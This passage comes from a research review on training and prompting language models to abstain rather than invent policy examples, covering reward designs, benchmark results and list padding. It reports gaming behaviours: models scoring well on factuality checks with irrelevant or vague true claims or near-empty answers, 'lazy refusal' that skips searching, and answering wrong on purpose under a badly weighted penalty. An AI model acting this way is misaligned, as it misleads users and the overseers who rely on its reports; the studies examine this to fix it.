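| | Rule and reasoning | 27.9 | 4.4 | 68.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Plain | 40.8 | 11.8 | 47.6 |
| | Rule | 13.3 | 19.6 | 67.1 |
| | Rule and reasoning | 12.4 | 7.8 | 79.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Plain | 76.0 | 0.9 | 23.2 |
| | Rule | 44.6 | 5.4 | 50.5 |
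| | Rule and reasoning | 24.8 | 4.9 | 70.9 |

With the plain instruction, all three models concluded "no" too readily (over-closure). Telling them to choose "unknown" when in doubt reduced this error but could cause the opposite one (under-closure). For Qwen, over-closure fell from 26.9% to 13.0%, while under-closure rose from 13.2% to 30.6%. Making a model review its first answer had mixed effects.

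The models did worst when the description only implied that a source was incomplete, for example by calling it a "highlights digest". Even with the rule and reasoning, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" in only 16.0% of these cases, Claude Haiku in 22.1% and Gemma in 6.7%. When a phrase such as "master index" implied that the source was complete, they correctly answered "no" more than 90% of the time. The models seem to have treated almost any list as complete unless the text stated otherwise.

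Some of the labels are debatable, because a "canonical register" may be incomplete. But that doesn't explain the main result, since most of the errors were on sources such as a "briefing summary", which few people would assume is complete.

In another version, the models had to describe what the question asked about and what the evidence covered before judging. When their final answer was wrong, the first mistake was most often in the description of the evidence (45% of Claude Haiku's errors, 50% of Qwen's and 72% of Gemma's).

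Min and colleagues then used real documents, and in one task asked the models whether a phrase was missing from the paper titles in two conference collections. With the rule and reasoning, the models were right at least 93% of the time when they saw the full list for only one collection. When they saw a selection of titles from both, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" 66.5% of the time, Claude Haiku 27.8% and Gemma 3.4%.

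That last case is most like a web search, which also returns a selection from a much larger collection, rarely with a warning that the selection is incomplete. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most accurate of the three on the main pairs, but it is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may make this mistake less often. None of the questions were about policy programmes.

### Applying the rule to tenant rewards

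Suppose the writer asks whether any city in a particular country pays tenants to report empty flats, and none of the sources below, which are invented, mentions such a scheme.

| Evidence | What it covers | Conclusion it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| The first 20 results of a web search | A selection of pages | "I found none" |
| A ministry newsletter about new housing schemes | A selection of schemes | "I found none" |
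| A complete list of the capital's housing programmes | The capital only | "The capital's list contains none" |
| A complete official register of every city's housing programmes | Every city, up to the register's date | "None is listed" |

"None is listed" is safer than "none exists" even with the full register. A city may have launched a scheme since the last update, or an official may have forgotten to register one. A tenants' union might also pay such rewards, which a register of city programmes would not include.

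Min and colleagues' rule allows only "no" and "unknown", but an empty search can still make a programme's existence less likely. Suppose a writer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that some city has such a programme, and that the search would find an existing one 60% of the time. After an empty search, the chance falls to 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or about 29%. If the search would find an existing programme 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%.

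Nobody knows these detection rates for a real search, but a writer can roughly estimate one by taking ten small housing schemes they know are real, describing each without its name, and counting how many the same kind of search finds. If it finds only four, its failure to find a tenant reward is weak evidence that none exists.

The writer can also narrow the claim to what the evidence covers. For example, one person could call the housing departments of a country's 20 largest cities in a week or two. If all 20 confirm that they pay no such reward, the writer can state in the brief that none of those cities pays one and give the date of the calls.

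## Rewards that make admitting ignorance better than guessing

Checking every name takes time, so it would help if assistants offered fewer false ones. Developers can work towards this by changing the reward in reinforcement learning so that a wrong answer scores worse than "I don't know". A model that is unsure enough then does better by abstaining, and the size of the penalty determines how unsure it has to be.

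### The size of the penalty

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ (lambda) points. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, the average reward for giving it is

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

Abstaining always earns 0, so answering pays only if this average is above zero, which means that

q > λ/(1 + λ)

The table applies the rule to a programme name that has a 40% chance of being right.

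| Penalty λ | Chance needed to answer | Average reward for giving the name | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.4 | Give the name |
| 1 | Above 50% | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | Abstain |
| 3 | Above 75% | 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 | Abstain |

A developer can also choose a confidence target p and compute the penalty that produces it, λ = p/(1 − p). A target of 75% needs a penalty of 3, 90% needs 9, and 99% needs 99.

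If no real programme fits the request, every name is wrong, so q, the chance that a name is correct, is 0, and even a tiny penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining the better choice. Many common tests have no such penalty, so an invented name scores no worse than abstaining.

The rule describes an ideal model, which knows its own chances and has learned to act on them.

### Rewards with three outcomes

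The simplest version sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method. The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If one response abstains and another is wrong, scoring both −1 doesn't teach the model which is better. Scoring the abstention 0 instead moves the model towards abstaining.

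They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and also tried two other rewards for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining *a*, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. The other columns show the model's results, in per cent, when it was given retrieved documents.

| Training | Chance needed | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
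|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Abstaining scored as wrong | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| Abstaining earns 0.5 | 75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for admitting ignorance from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 percentage points and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it again to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1. Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0, but that setting trains directly for their main score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. A ministry that would rather avoid one false precedent than gain two real ones might reasonably choose 0.5.

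Smaller models can respond much more sharply to changes in the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two of them on multiple-choice medical questions and varied that reward from −0.5 to 0.3. Each cell gives the percentages of questions the model got right, got wrong and abstained on.

| Reward for abstaining | Chance needed | Granite 3.3, 2B | Qwen 3, 4B |
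|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The test used only about 100 questions, so each figure could be off by as much as 10 points, but that can't explain a swing from 0% to 100%. A likely reason for the swing is that Granite was right about 47% of the time and could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Abstaining on everything is then the best policy once the required chance of being right exceeds 47%.

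Training can also produce a model that never abstains. On open-ended maths problems, Granite almost never abstained before training, and never did after reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25. A model has to try abstaining before a reward can reinforce it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains that if every response in a group is an answer, changing the penalty for answering shifts all their scores equally, and comparing each score with the group's average cancels the change.

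Jha and colleagues partly solved this by first training Granite to imitate examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, Granite got 35% of the maths problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. The untrained model got 46% right and 54% wrong. A request for a policy example is also open-ended, so a model that always names a programme may need a similar first step.

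### Letting the user set the target

A fixed penalty suits only one level of risk. Someone collecting ideas for a campaign may accept names that are right half the time, while someone drafting a minister's speech may want 95%. One model could serve both if it followed a confidence target that users set in the request.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to decide whether to answer or abstain based on a target it was given. They drew a random target for each maths problem, told the model the target and the matching penalty, and scored it accordingly. The model's behaviour hardly changed with the target, and it often abstained even when the target was 0. The researchers concluded that training on so many targets at once was too noisy.

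*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) identifies a more specific cause. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose a group of four responses contains one abstention and three wrong answers.

| | Target 50% | Target 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a wrong answer | 1 | 9 |
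| Scores | 0, −1, −1, −1 | 0, −9, −9, −9 |
| Group's average | −0.75 | −6.75 |
| Abstention's lead over the average | 0.75 | 6.75 |
| Lead after dividing by the standard deviation | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The division erases the difference between the targets, as it does in any group with only two kinds of outcome. Abstaining always scores higher than a wrong answer and lower than a right one, so in these groups the target can affect only how strongly the model learns, and the division removes that effect. Groups with all three outcomes keep some information about the target, but they were rare and became rarer during training. Eventually most groups contained only one outcome, and the model learned nothing from them.

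Their method, RLEC, keeps the subtraction and drops the division. The penalty then grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, so a few questions with high targets can dominate the training. To prevent this, RLEC multiplies all the rewards by (1 − p)^b, where p is the target. This doesn't change the best choice, because every outcome is multiplied by the same positive number. With b = 1 and a target of 90%, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9, which is still a ratio of 1 to 9.

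The value of b rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish targets early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 1, it hardly distinguished them.

He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 30,000 maths and factual questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A user who asked for 90% would therefore still have received nearly twice as many errors as they had agreed to. Changing the target had little effect on models trained with TruthRL's reward or Wu and colleagues' method.

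The shortfall was much worse on obscure facts, which are the best comparison for small municipal programmes. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, the model got only about 5% right when it had to answer them all. Its accuracy on this set fell short of the target by 38 percentage points, averaged over targets from 0% to 90%, compared with 39 points after ordinary training. On primary-school maths, it met every target.

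RLEC raised the model's net score on SimpleQA-Verified from −0.213 to −0.107. A model that always abstained would score 0. The answers it gave were about as unreliable as before, so the gain probably came from answering less often. A 30-billion-parameter version had much the same trouble on that benchmark, but on the obscure facts in AA-Omniscience its average shortfall fell from 27 points to 21.

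### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach asks the model for an answer and a confidence, and rewards it for getting both right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call theirs reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It uses the Brier score, a rule from weather forecasting that penalises the squared gap between a stated probability and what happened:

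reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. For a programme name with a 40% chance of being right, the honest figure earns the most:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.07 |

An honest model's average reward is q², which rises with its chance of being right, so the formula also rewards the model for giving its best answer. Wu and colleagues showed that averaging the reward for answering or abstaining over all confidence targets gives much the same formula.

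Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about short texts, some with the relevant paragraphs removed. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 after RLCR. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%.

However, RLCR doesn't make the model abstain. The model would still write the doubtful programme name with "40%" beside it, and somebody would have to decide whether to show it. If an editor copies the name without the number, the reader is no better off. The numbers can also be coarse. The RLCR model from He and colleagues used only multiples of 10%, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that on programming tasks such models gave the same few confidence values to right and wrong answers.

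The weight on the confidence penalty also matters. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty, an answer with a 40% chance of being right, honestly reported at 40% confidence, scores −0.08 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. Whenever the chance of being right is below 50%, the model gets a higher average reward for answering wrong on purpose than for trying.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that this happens in practice when they compared reward formulas on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, the doubled penalty cut accuracy on one set of factual questions from 63% to 53% for easy questions and from 21% to 10% for hard ones. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of maths problems but hardly changed on another.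 The single-weight formula kept accuracy close to the original on the factual questions.

Some of the failed answers were "Unknown" with 0% confidence. For a policy writer, that is better than a guess with a 40% chance of being right, so the doubled penalty partly acts as a crude reward for abstaining. But the formula gives the same reward to an invented programme with 0% confidence, which is dangerous if the confidence figure gets separated from the answer.

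*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a confidence-based penalty for wrong answers with a direct reward for abstaining. A wrong answer loses between 1 and 1.5 points, depending on how high a probability the model gave its words. The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other responses to the same question. If six other responses are all wrong, abstaining earns about 0.49 points, and if all six are right, it loses about 0.49. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it would usually get wrong, and nobody has to label in advance which questions it can answer.

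On three sets of factual questions, a Llama model trained with CalibraRL got an average of 68.7% of the questions it answered right, compared with 64.6% with TruthRL. Its average net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 21.8 with both methods. On one of the three sets, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 19% to 12% of all questions and right answers from 34% to 27%, so the model lost about one right answer for each wrong one it avoided. The gain was clearer with a Qwen model, whose net score rose from 15.4 to 20.9.

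### Changing only the prompt

All these methods require control over the model's training. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested what a user can achieve with instructions alone. In their prompt, they ask the model to state its confidence, list five principles such as making no assumptions without evidence, and announce payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Under those payoffs, answering is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 70%.

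They asked three fairly small models about obscure facts. Whenever a model abstained, they made it guess anyway, which showed whether its answer would have been right. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini as percentages.

| Prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97 | 53 | 99 |
| "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" (paraphrased) | 29 | 22 | 47 |
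| I-CALM | 56 | 36 | 81 |

Permission to abstain gave the most accurate answers but withheld more than half of the right ones. With it, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions. I-CALM avoided that, but its 36% error rate was above the 30% maximum expected of a well-calibrated model under those payoffs. For GPT-5 mini, keeping only the answers with the highest stated confidence worked slightly better, with 32% wrong at the same share of questions answered.

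The models don't seem to calculate expected payoffs. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have made GPT-5 mini abstain unless it was almost certain, but its error rate barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut the error rate to 28.5%. A writer who wants fewer invented examples will probably do better by stressing that "I don't know of one" is a good answer than by describing how bad a false example would be.

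### The cost in useful answers

Any model can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might do as well as the first on the 5% it is most confident about, so a fair comparison has to hold the share of questions answered constant.

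When they did this, TruthRL still beat a filter that withheld the original model's least confident answers, because TruthRL's training had also taught the model to answer better. With a good measure of confidence, the filter was just as good as TruthRL at choosing which answers to withhold.

They then trained models for accuracy alone and added a filter that read the models' internal signals. The filtered models' average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and they won 17 of 27 comparisons. That is a small lead, but a developer can make a filter stricter or looser without retraining the model.

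They also report that the share of questions TruthRL answered barely changed when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. This conflicts with Wei and colleagues' own results, in which abstentions rose from 15% to 34%, and even more with the collapse of Jha and colleagues' Granite model. The three groups used different data and settings, so a developer can't assume that a reward that worked for one model will produce the same balance of answers and abstentions in another.

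The order in which a model learns things may explain some of this. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied reward schemes that give a fixed amount for a response nobody checks, including "I don't know". In one experiment, a small model initially answered 70.1% of school maths problems correctly. At that accuracy, in the terms used above, abstaining on every problem would earn a higher reward than answering every problem if the penalty exceeded 2.34.

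Across seven set-ups covering logic, code and maths, training never eliminated the model's attempts to answer when, from the start, they earned more reward on average than admitting ignorance. When they earned slightly less, the outcome could depend on whether the model improved before it stopped trying. A developer might therefore start with a mild penalty for wrong answers and raise it once the model has learned to answer well. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar schedule on logic problems, and the model kept attempting them under a reward that otherwise eliminated most attempts.

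A model that can search the web may also learn to abstain instead of searching, because abstaining takes one sentence and searching takes many steps. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "lazy refusal" and counters it by lowering the reward for abstaining whenever the model abstains too often. Someone looking for a precedent would have trouble noticing lazy refusal, since the model could write "I searched and found none" after one search or after twenty.

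### Confidence on unfamiliar subjects

Developers are unlikely to train a model on questions about municipal housing schemes, so the habit of abstaining has to carry over from other training questions. It did so fairly well in Wei and colleagues' tests. They trained Llama only on CRAG, then tested it without retrieved documents on a harder set of questions that require several facts. Its wrong answers fell from 65% to 16%, while its right answers fell from 10.5% to 8.2%.

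The model's stated confidence was less reliable on unfamiliar questions. On six sets of questions unlike its training data, Damani and colleagues' RLCR model had an average gap of 0.21 between confidence and accuracy, seven times its gap on familiar questions but still much smaller than the 0.46 after ordinary training. The model also gave high confidence to contradictory answers. For example, it might give 70% to each of two founding dates for the same programme.

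The choice of training questions matters too. In the CalibraRL experiments, when Llama trained on trivia and then faced questions that combine facts from several documents, its wrong answers slightly outnumbered its right ones. It gave more right answers than wrong when it had trained on questions of that kind.

A separate model that only estimates confidence may carry over better to new subjects. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained one on maths and found that its lead over RLCR and similar methods was larger on factual questions. Wu and colleagues also saw some carry-over in a 4-billion-parameter model trained to state its confidence in maths answers. On obscure facts, its calibration was about as good as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer of the questions correctly.

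### Published work by developers

Some of this research comes from large AI companies. Twelve of TruthRL's fifteen authors worked at Meta, and researchers at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, worked on RLEC and the study by Wu and colleagues. The experiments used fairly small open models. These papers show that the companies have studied rewards for abstaining, but not that Meta or ByteDance uses them in its public assistants. A product's behaviour can't settle that either, because imitation training, a filter or a hidden instruction could also make a model abstain more often.

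### Requests without an answer key

The training questions in these studies mostly have one known answer, so a program can mark each response. Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. A request for an example of a city that pays tenants to report empty flats has no known answer for a program to check against.

A developer could have a second model search for each programme that the first one names. But that checker will miss some real programmes, which will lower the reward for some true answers. Suppose it confirms 80% of real programmes and never accepts a false one. With a confidence target of 75%, naming a programme would raise the expected reward only if the chance that it was real exceeded 0.75 ÷ 0.8, or about 94%. The model would learn to withhold many real examples, especially from small towns whose programmes are hard to find online.

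A checker that looks up only the name causes the opposite problem. It will give full marks when the model names a real reporting line but wrongly says that it pays tenants. Training would then replace invented examples with misdescribed ones, so the checker also has to confirm that the example has the feature the user asked for.

The three outcomes are also too few for this kind of request. An honest near match, such as a city that takes reports but pays nothing for them, is neither a right answer nor an abstention, so a developer has to decide how much to reward it. Rewarding it no more than "I don't know" gives the model no incentive to mention it, while rewarding it as much as a real match gives the model little incentive to look for one. An intermediate reward, given only if the answer states what is missing, would encourage the model to offer the nearest real programme without passing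 it off as the one requested.

Training also needs some requests that no real example fits, or the model will rarely learn that a reasonable-sounding request can have no answer. The state programme records proposed earlier for testing could supply these requests, but a developer would have to use different policy areas for training and testing. Otherwise, the model could score well by memorising which requests have no match.

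## Training on lists and long documents

Most of the rewards described so far score an answer as right, wrong or "I don't know", which suits a question with one answer. A policy brief may name ten programmes, of which eight are described correctly, one is misdescribed and one is invented. A single score for the whole brief, whether "wrong" or "mostly right", ignores either the eight useful precedents or the two errors that an opponent could find.

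Long lists are risky even when a model is reliable. If each of ten names has a 95% chance of being real and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are real is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one is false. To cut that risk to 5%, each name would need a 99.5% chance of being real. The errors probably cluster, because a model that knows little about a subject will tend to get several names wrong together. Clustering makes a list with no errors more likely, but it also means that lists with errors contain more of them.

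If an assistant is asked for three examples and has only two real ones, the best response may be to give just those two. Training then has to score the shorter list higher than a full list with an invented third entry.

### Lists padded to the requested length

In 2024, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, in *From Loops to Oops*, asked open models for 25 items in categories that had no more than 15, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. Within a single list, the models tended to move from correct items to made-up ones and then to repetition. The researchers also asked for lists about people who did not exist. Pythia models with under a billion parameters made up about 15% of their items. Larger ones made up over 30% because they repeated themselves less. None of the Pythia models abstained.

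Newer models still pad their lists. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, asked eight open-weight models to extract items from real documents, such as the requests in an email. When a document held fewer items than the stated minimum, 55.4% of the lists were too long, compared with 34.5% when the researchers stated no number. One email contained a single request, but the instructions called for at least three. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, another sentence and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

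Most of the extra entries were like that sign-off, real text of the wrong kind. About half of all extra entries would pass a check that they appear in the document. The equivalent in a policy brief is a misdescribed example, such as a real housing scheme described as paying tenants when it pays them nothing.

Telling the models that a shorter list was fine removed the extra padding on average, but they missed more of the true items (24.3%, up from 17.0%). Sending a short list back with an error message made padding much worse. Among the lists Qwen3.5-9B had to redo, the share that were too long rose from 10% to 69%. A writer who replies "I asked for three" to a short list might get a similar result.

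Forms create the same pressure. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 acknowledged missing data 98% of the time in free text, but invented an answer in all 40 trials when a form had a required field. A briefing template with a required box for "successful example" could have the same effect.

### Turning checked claims into a reward

To calculate the reward for a long answer, a developer's software usually splits the answer into claims, searches for evidence on each one, and has a second model judge whether the search results support that claim. A formula then combines those judgements into a single score.

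Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did this at Meta with Llama 3.1 8B. They first cut the checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, which made it practical to score new answers throughout training. Their reward has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

- **F** is the number of supported claims and **T** the total number of claims, so the first part mainly measures accuracy.
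- The second part rewards detail.
- **W** is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. It discourages irrelevant answers.
- **λ** and **μ** set the weight of the last two parts.

The main version gave no separate weight to detail (λ = 0) and set μ at 0.1. Averaged over six tests, the share of claims with support rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. A judge model preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time, so the gain in accuracy didn't make the answers less helpful. All these measurements were automatic, with no human check.

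*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) instead subtracts a fixed 0.6 from the score for every claim. A true claim adds a net 0.4 and a false one loses 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected score only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. This works like a confidence target applied to each claim separately. The model also outputs a confidence level for each claim, and the system drops the least certain ones before writing the final answer.

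On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. Most of the gain came from training the model to state its confidence more accurately, and the reward for true claims then added only 1.2 percentage points. For lists of policy examples too, identifying doubtful entries may matter more than learning to produce better ones. The model's stated confidence still wasn't very reliable. On biographies, it differed from actual accuracy by an average of 0.189, compared with 0.124 for the original model.

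### Failing an answer for one error

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter reward. A checking model compares the whole answer with passages from the web. The answer earns 0 if the model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

With this reward, Qwen3-8B wrote much shorter biographies. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly everything the model left out was false. Across two long-form tests, the share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. A claim-by-claim reward did almost as well, at 40.6%, but it cut the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 for the whole-answer reward.

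The share of explicit instructions that the model followed fell from 87.2% to 85.2% on one test. When the model could decline short questions, it also gave somewhat fewer correct answers.

The table shows how three rewards would score possible answers to a request for three programmes. It treats each programme as one claim, assumes perfect checking and leaves out the Meta formula's terms for detail and relevance.

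| Answer | Meta's accuracy term | Whole-answer reward | Cost of 0.6 per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three real programmes | 0.75 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Two real programmes | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Two real, one invented | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Three invented | 0 | 0 | −1.8 |
| "I know of none" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under all three rewards, an answer that names two real programmes scores higher than one that adds an invented third. But Meta's accuracy term scores an honest admission of having no example no higher than an answer with three invented ones. The whole-answer reward scores the admission as high as an answer with three real examples, so something else must encourage the model to name any. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a penalty for departing too far from the original model's behaviour. When they set that penalty too low, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers.

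Subtracting a fixed amount for each claim ranks all five answers sensibly. However, Liu and Wang give a score of −1 to any answer that fails their format and relevance checks, regardless of its claims. An answer with no claims might fail those checks, so a developer would need to exempt honest admissions.

The choice of reward also affects how long the model's lists should be. If each name has a 95% chance of being real, the whole-answer reward favors short lists, because a list of two earns it 90% of the time and a list of ten only 60%. The fixed penalty favors longer lists, because ten names earn 3.5 on average and two earn 0.7, even though the list of ten has a 40% chance of containing an error. The whole-answer reward suits a brief that will be printed without further checks, while the fixed penalty suits a list that somebody will check.

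Each reward is only as accurate as its checker. If a model invents a programme that no web page mentions, the checker will find nothing that contradicts it, so the answer could earn the full whole-answer reward. Treating every unsupported claim as false would catch the invention, but would also penalise real programmes that are hard to find online. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared a widely used claim checker with two human annotators. On claims where the annotators agreed with each other, the checker was correct for 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

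### Attempts to repeat the gains

Other researchers have had mixed results with these rewards. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried a claim-by-claim reward and a whole-answer reward on several models. They used a score from 0 to 100 that combines accuracy with detail. Each reward raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by about 6.5 points, but neither changed Qwen3-8B's by more than half a point.

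Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods, including Meta's reward, and none substantially improved on the original model. They gave the Meta method about a tenth of its published training and changed only a small add-on to the model, so this isn't a fair test of the full method. They did not test the whole-answer reward. Still, a developer can't assume that a published gain will carry over to another model, let alone to policy examples.

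### How models game the checks

A model in training can learn to score well by adding true but irrelevant claims, which don't make its answers more useful. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment at Meta, the model identified him as an immigration attorney, wrote that few details were available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded accuracy and detail without relevance, the share of supported claims reached 74.5%, their highest figure, but the judge preferred only 36.9% of the answers to the original model's. A model trained this way might respond to a request for tenant reward schemes with a page of accurate housing law.

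A model can also score well under a claim-by-claim reward by writing vaguer claims. "Several cities have tried incentives for reporting empty homes" is hard to refute, but it names no city that a policy writer could cite. Chen, Asai and colleagues observed that this kind of reward could encourage such general, trivially true statements.

A model can also raise its share of supported claims by making fewer claims. When Amatya and colleagues asked for biographies, FAITH, a method designed around short questions, produced answers of one word or one sentence. It had the highest share of supported claims of any method they tested, 37.4%, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per biography, compared with 12.0 for the original model. Some training runs with another method, KnowRL, ended with the model refusing almost everything.

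*Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a reward that requires each part of an answer to be necessary as well as correct, which would discourage the housing-law response. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts that a good answer should cover, which discourages very short answers. When a user asks for examples, the checklist could consist of programmes that the model can already describe correctly.

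Citing a real page that doesn't support the example is harder to prevent, and it was the main fault in KPMG's case studies. A reward that checks only for a working link would encourage it. The judge model in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) checks each statement against the cited passage and rates it as fully supported, partially supported or unsupported. A statement about a council's reporting line could still count as partially supported if the cited page confirms the line's name, date and telephone number but not the payment to tenants. But the payment is the reason for citing the reporting line, so a version of the judge for policy writing should give no credit for this kind of partial support.

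*Proof-of-Use* (2025) tests whether a model relies on its sources. The software replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures how much the model's judgement of their usefulness changes. If it hardly changes, the model probably wasn't using the passages. This would catch citations the model didn't use but not sources it used and misread, so a developer would also need a check for misreading.

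### Example answers and unfamiliar facts

Earlier work relied more on fine-tuning with a fixed set of chosen answers or with pairs of better and worse answers. Amatya and colleagues describe FLAME, a 2024 method that has the model imitate its own answers to factual questions instead of answers written by people. It then trains the model to prefer answers with a higher share of supported claims. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt FLAME with a 70-billion-parameter model, they reproduced the gain in accuracy, but the model became less helpful, contrary to the original claim.

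Other researchers worked on linguistic calibration, which means matching how certain a claim sounds to how likely it is to be true. Liu and Wang point out that most calibration methods produced a single confidence figure for the whole response. If an answer names three programmes, the reader can't tell from one figure which of them to check.

FLAME uses the model's own answers because fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can do harm. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite several studies which found that this may increase hallucination. A likely reason is that the model learns to state things its earlier training gave it no basis for. A model fine-tuned on a thousand little-known council schemes might remember some of them, but it might also become more likely to invent names of schemes for cities it knows nothing about.

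Reinforcement learning can also teach a model its own mistakes. If a model states several false facts while reasoning but still reaches the right answer, the reward may reinforce those false facts along with the rest of the text. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) extracted such errors from six open models and tested whether the models later picked them in multiple-choice questions. Recall of the rewarded errors rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 for errors on questions outside the training set. The models also became less likely to abstain when tested on the rewarded errors.

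Correcting the error in the model's reasoning made almost no difference. A model that considers the invented Tessel Bay scheme, rejects it and then names a real one could therefore become slightly more likely to accept Tessel Bay later. Multiple-choice tests don't measure how often a model would repeat the error in a brief, but the finding is a good reason to check the reasoning as well as the final list.

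Luo and colleagues built example answers that avoid both problems fairly well. They had each model reason and answer as usual, then checked each reasoning step against search results and labelled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer, removing or toning down anything that came from an unreliable step and adding nothing new. The average share of supported claims in these answers rose from 68% to 80%. The models learned to produce both the labels and the revised answers.

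This raised Llama 3.1 8B's combined score for accuracy and detail from 61.5 to 71.8. A method that made the same model refuse whole answers scored only 24.2, because refusing also discards everything the model got right. Giving two examples when the user asked for three is much more like keeping the reliable parts of an answer than refusing all of it.

### A proposed training set for policy examples

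None of these studies trained a model on requests for real policies. The design proposed below combines parts of them, and nobody has tested it.

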